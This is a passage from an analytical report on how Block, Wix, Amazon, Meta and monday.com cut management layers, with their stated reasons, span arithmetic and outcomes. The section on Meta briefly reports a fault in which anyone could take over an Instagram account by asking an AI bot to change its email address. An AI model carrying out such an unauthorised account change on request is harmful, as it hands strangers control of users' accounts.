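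A second model covers customers. Block processes payments for both buyers and sellers, and it wants to use those transactions to work out the state of each customer's finances. Dorsey and Botha give the example of a restaurant about to enter a slow season. The system detects that cash is getting tight, puts together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner looks for one. No product manager has to think of the idea, because the software combines loan and repayment tools that already exist as separate "capabilities". When it can't help because Block lacks some capability, the company learns what to build next.

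The company would then need only three kinds of employee:

- Individual contributors build and run the systems. They are specialists, and the company model gives them the background that a manager used to provide.
- Directly responsible individuals, or DRIs, each own a problem that cuts across teams, often for a limited time.
- Player-coaches help other people improve at their work while still writing code or designing products themselves.

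Suppose too many small restaurants are leaving Square. Block gives a DRI 90 days to deal with it. She asks the company model what the lending and design teams are working on, then takes a programmer from one and a designer from the other. A player-coach reviews the programmer's code and advises him, but doesn't set his priorities. After 90 days the group breaks up. In an ordinary company, the heads of lending and design would probably have had to agree to release their people before the work could begin.

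For now, individual contributors and DRIs report to player-coaches, so player-coaches are managers who also do other work. Dorsey said on Sequoia's podcast that he eventually wants coaching to be an assignment, not a reporting line.

He said there were then probably five people at most between him and any other employee, and he wanted to cut that to two or three by the end of the year. Ideally, he said, all 6,000 employees would report to him.

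A company of 6,000 needs about nine direct reports per manager if there are three people between Dorsey and the lowest level, which is just above the limit in the essay, and about 18 if there are two. Block could get to three layers through an ordinary reorganisation, but getting to two would require either very light management or software that does most of what the essay promises.

### Objections to the plan

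Managers do more than pass on information. Dorsey and Botha assign priority-setting to the DRIs and developing people to the player-coaches, but their essay doesn't explain who decides pay, who dismisses poor performers, or what happens when two DRIs want the same programmer. The essay gives a DRI "full authority" to take people from other teams, so two DRIs in that position will need somebody above them to choose.

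Better information wouldn't settle that sort of dispute or remove most queues. In the earlier example, the monday.com developer's request waited five weeks for another group. With a company model, she could have learned on the first day that the group was busy, but she would still have had to wait.

The records may also be unreliable. Dorsey says news travels badly through a hierarchy because people leave things out for political or emotional reasons. They would still have those reasons if an AI system read their messages. An employee who knows that the chief executive can ask the system about her project may well write more cautiously, and the system will then give confident but wrong answers about it.

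The essay mentions Zappos, the games company Valve and the music service Spotify as companies whose experiments with flatter structures ran into trouble as they grew. Dorsey and Botha argue that those companies lacked technology that could do the coordinating. Brian Halligan, the podcast's host, had a similar experience at HubSpot, the software company he helped to build. He abolished job titles and organisation charts about four years in, but his staff hated it and he brought them back after nine months. He too thinks he lacked an intelligent system to help with decisions. That may be right, but Google's engineers missed having someone to advise them on their careers, and more information about the company would not have helped with that.

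The plan may also concentrate power. Dorsey said his most consistent mistake as a chief executive had been "just delegating too much". Block used to have separate chief executives for Square and Cash App, and he felt that they were turning it into a holding company with two cultures. He has since replaced them with departments that serve the whole company. Wulf found a similar wish to get closer to the business among chief executives who flattened their companies long before AI. Having everybody report to Dorsey might give employees more freedom, because he couldn't supervise 6,000 people. Or it might let him step into any project he liked, using a system that gives him full information about it.

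Monday.com is moving in the opposite direction, giving CRM and service their own developers, salespeople and budgets, much as Block once separated Square from Cash App. Both companies say their changes will make them faster. They can both be right, because Square and Cash App gain from sharing customers, while a support desk and a sales team may want different things from monday.com. This suggests that a company can remove management layers whether it wants its teams to be more independent or less.

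### Block since February

Six months after the layoffs, Dorsey said the best proof of the new structure was how fast Block was releasing products. PYMNTS's *Block's AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* reports that AI was by then involved in nearly every change to the code that runs Block's products, and that changes per engineer had risen by 150%. If the number of engineers fell by 40% over the same period, as total staff did, the remaining engineers were making about 50% more changes than the whole department had before.

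That is impressive, but a change can be anything from a new product to a fixed typo, and AI tools make it easy to produce many small ones. It is also evidence about programming rather than management, since engineers with good AI tools might have sped up just as much under their old managers.

Dorsey's example was Buzz, a workspace that Block, a payments company, built with a very small team and uses internally. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), AI agents join Buzz as members alongside employees, and the software logs everything they do under their own identities. Block released Buzz as free, open-source software on 21 July, the day before monday.com announced its layoffs. Monday.com was reorganising to sell the same kind of product, a shared workspace for people and agents.

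Block has so far grown almost as fast as before its layoffs, with about 40% fewer people. Its gross profit grew 24% in the last quarter before them, according to Munis (2026) in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, and 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. The company expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year.

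In February Dorsey had defended making one very large cut by saying that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". On 4 November Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, according to the entertainment site Baller Alert, which summarised a Business Insider report and quoted the internal notice in some detail. The notice covered customer operations, risk operations and the staff who produce training material. It mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" and changes to some reporting lines. Block had not disclosed how many people were affected and declined to comment. The new cuts may be small, but they make it harder to believe that Block had calculated the right size for the company in February, even with the margin it allowed for mistakes.

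Employees' accounts are more negative than Dorsey's. WIRED's *Inside the Rolling Layoffs at Jack Dorsey's Block* describes anxiety about performance, mandatory use of generative AI and falling morale. In a complaint submitted for a company-wide meeting, one employee called morale "probably the worst I've felt in four years". These accounts followed a smaller round of layoffs in early February. They show that Block's workforce was unhappy when the experiment began, but not whether the new structure works.

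In October Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, predicted that companies would soon list AI agents on their organisation charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, quotes her saying that agents, like people, "need to be developed over time", with background information and goals that may change. Ahuja expects employees to do this. Giving others goals and context is much of a manager's job, so if she is right, everyone else will take on some of the management work that Block is taking away from managers. A manager's eight individual contributors may together look after dozens of agents.

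### Wix

Wix is the closest comparison with monday.com because it earns mostly dollars, pays most of its staff in shekels and has a founder, Avishai Abrahami, as chief executive. It had 5,277 employees at the end of March, according to RTTNews' *Wix To Cut About 20% Of Workforce Amid AI Shift*, and announced on 28 May that it would cut about 1,000 jobs.

Abrahami gave the exchange rate as his first reason for Wix's layoffs and AI as his second. In the letter quoted in CTech's *Wix confirms 20% layoffs as CEO warns of AI era reset*, he called AI the biggest change in how companies are built since the programming languages of the 1970s. He wrote that it went beyond adopting new tools and would change how companies think and manage. Wix had already created jobs for this way of working, titled "Xengineer" and "Creators". In the passages CTech quotes, he didn't claim that AI was doing the work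 of the people who were leaving.

Wix's CEO was more candid about managers than monday.com's founders were. Globes' *Wix CEO blames strong shekel for layoffs* (2026) quotes him promising that fewer layers would bring faster decisions and clearer ownership, then admitting that "it also means a smaller number of people."

Removing management layers can explain only a minority of Wix's 1,000 job cuts. If the average Wix manager had six direct reports, the company would have had about 880 managers. Raising the average to eight would have reduced that to about 660, so even if every surplus manager left, flattening would explain only about 220 of the cuts. The other 780 people presumably lost their jobs because Wix needed to spend less or needed fewer people to do its work.

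Wix had reason to spend less. HRD's *Wix axes 20% of its workforce as AI layoffs reshape global tech* reports a net loss of $57.5 million for the first quarter, and Wix's shares had lost nearly half their value since January. Monday.com was in better financial shape, so its denial that it was cutting costs is more plausible than the same denial would have been from Wix. But it faced the same exchange rate and much the same investor worries, and Abrahami was more open with his employees about finances than Mann and Zinman were.

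### Amazon

In a message to employees on 28 January, Amazon (2026) said it was cutting about 16,000 roles as part of an effort to strengthen the organisation by "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Amazon didn't mention AI in the message, and described the cuts as completing changes that some teams had finished in October 2025.

The October round had removed about 14,000 corporate jobs. Chain Store Age puts the two rounds together at close to 10% of a corporate workforce of roughly 350,000. It also cites a Reuters report that the October cuts were part of a wider effort to reduce expenses and correct for pandemic overhiring.

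The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon has said it plans to replace corporate workers with generative AI. Yet Amazon blamed bureaucracy for this particular cut. Monday.com blamed AI for its own layoffs but denies that AI replaced anyone. Neither position is contradictory, but both companies chose the explanation that suited their business. Amazon can look efficient without alarming its remaining staff about AI, and monday.com has an AI product to sell.

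Amazon's push to reduce management layers predates these layoffs. In September 2024 chief executive Andy Jassy told his senior executives to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers in their organisations by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. Munis quotes him complaining that well-meaning middle managers "want to put their fingerprint on everything", which is an objection to approvals, not technology.

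A department with 700 individual contributors and 100 managers has a ratio of seven to one, and would need just over eight to one to meet Jassy's target. It could dismiss 14 managers, move 12 managers into individual contributor jobs, or hire 105 more individual contributors. Fewer moves than dismissals are needed because each move also adds an individual contributor. None of these changes necessarily removes a layer, since the department could take the managers from several levels without eliminating any level.

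Unlike monday.com's promise of "fewer management layers", the target can be checked. But an executive might meet it by changing people's job titles without changing their work, and a department that dismissed individual contributors would have to cut managers at an even faster rate to meet it.

### Meta

Meta has the widest reported spans. In March its new applied AI engineering team was to have 50 employees per manager. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that 25 is usually considered the outer limit, and quotes André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Bayes Business School in London, predicting that the arrangement would "end in tragedy". At Harter's recommended 15 to 30 minutes a week with each person, a manager of 50 would spend 12.5 to 25 hours a week in individual conversations, which a manager who also has to write code could not do.

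Meta reorganised the whole company in May 2026. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) describes a memo in which Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, announced that Meta would eliminate managerial roles and move 7,000 employees to AI projects, alongside layoffs of 10% of the workforce. She wrote that many departments could now work with a "flatter structure" of smaller teams. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*, so 10% is about 7,800 jobs.

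International Business Times UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff* reports that some Meta teams went from about eight employees per manager to as many as 50, and that some managers had to become individual contributors.

Meta also wanted "pods" of three to five people, so one manager could be responsible for ten pods of five. The pods would have to manage their own daily work, because their manager would have about four hours a week for each.

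Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave productivity as the reason. On an earnings call in April she said the company wanted to use AI tools to "substantially increase our productivity", and that its engineers' output was already accelerating, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under an internal plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, executives considered going much further, shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and having AI agents do much of the daily work under human supervision. Reuters later investigated the plan, drawing on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and on more than 20 people with knowledge of the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* adds that the plan would have shrunk middle-management layers and used "agent-assisted analysis"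 to help decide what people worked on each day. Software would thus have taken over some of a manager's job of setting priorities, a modest version of Block's idea.

Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for Meta's second round of layoffs, due in November, the night before the first round. Reuters did not find out why. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that by then employees were in open revolt, some investors doubted that Meta's spending on AI would pay off, and internal data had begun to suggest that the agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains. Agents have improved since May, so the same test might turn out better now. But Meta has far more engineers and computing power than monday.com, so if its agents weren't ready to replace whole teams in the spring, monday.com's denial that it was replacing people with AI is easier to believe.

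The part of the plan that Meta carried out seems to have gone badly. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes low morale, many resignations and a series of embarrassing faults. One fault let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled with the remaining work.

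Meta also transferred 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training, so removing managers does not explain all of these problems. Gergely found that some of those engineers were the only people who properly understood their systems, and losing them would have caused trouble however many managers their teams had.

His comments on team size are more useful for judging monday.com's plans. Software companies need engineers on call to deal with faults at any hour, and he reckons a healthy rota needs at least six people. In a team of four, if one person is on holiday and another is off sick, two are left to do everything. Small teams can share a rota, but then each team has to understand the others' code and tell them about changes, which brings back some of the dependency between teams that Zinman wants to remove.

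### Four reasons for the same change

The companies gave four main reasons for flattening, and most gave more than one.

| Stated reason | Who gave it | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the coordinating | Block, and Meta in part of its internal plan | Removing managers even if no one else leaves |
| AI makes each worker more productive | Block and Meta | Employing fewer people of every kind, or producing more |
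| Bureaucracy had grown | Amazon, and to some extent Wix and monday.com | Removing managers or approvals, with or without AI |
| A new product needs a new organisation | Monday.com | Moving people and authority to the new product |

Only two of these reasons are directly about managers. If AI makes workers more productive, a company may need fewer of them, and a smaller company needs fewer managers, but it loses layers only as a by-product. Block relied on the productivity argument in February, when it decided to cut 40% of its jobs. It published its argument about coordination at the end of March, after making most of its decisions about jobs. Dorsey had mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" from the start, so he didn't invent the coordination argument afterwards.

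Monday.com is the only one of the five companies whose main reason was a new product, and that reason has the weakest connection to management layers. Its reasons for removing layers mostly resemble Amazon's, since it also complained to employees about meetings and friction. Unlike Amazon, it connected that complaint to AI.

Block's argument about coordination would also have suited monday.com, whose boards already hold much of the information Dorsey wants in his company model. But the argument would have contradicted the denial by monday.com's founders that AI had replaced anyone.

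These companies all cut management layers but gave such different reasons that readers should be a little suspicious of the reasons. Flat structures may help with several problems at once, but chief executives also watch one another. In February, Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August he was still arguing that other businesses could copy Block's strategy. A chief executive who already wanted to cut costs could use these examples to make the cuts sound respectable. Outsiders can't tell from what the five companies have published whether they imitated others or made their own judgements.

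### Whether managers are disappearing generally

Five large announcements are too few to establish a trend, and the companies are all in technology and were chosen because they announced a flattening. Layoff totals don't help much either, because they can include any mix of managers and individual contributors. SiliconANGLE's May report, for example, cites a tracker that had by then counted about 134,000 technology job losses in 2026.

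Gallup's surveys are better evidence because they cover American employers in general. If the number of employees stayed the same, the rise in the average span between 2024 and 2025 would mean about a tenth fewer managers. But a few very large teams alone could produce such a rise. If 100 managers have six people each and three of the teams then grow to 50, the average rises by more than a fifth, from 6 to 7.3, even though the other 97 teams stay the same size. The figures could therefore reflect a general widening of spans or a small number of employers doing what Meta did.

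The O'Reilly survey found that some software managers have taken on larger teams. But that finding alone doesn't show how many managers had smaller teams, or how many had lost their jobs and so weren't surveyed as managers.

Whether AI is the cause is even less certain. Fortune cites a January report by Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, which found that many layoffs chief executives attributed to AI were the result of earlier overhiring. Block, Amazon and monday.com had all hired quickly before they cut jobs. Companies were also removing managers before AI became a new reason to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers "in recent years", and Jassy set his target when AI agents could do little of an office worker's job.

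Some of those managers may also come back. Zuckerberg was already trying to flatten Meta in 2023, as it finished laying off a quarter of its staff. Gergely points out that Meta then hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount in 2025. By May 2026 it was eliminating managerial roles again.
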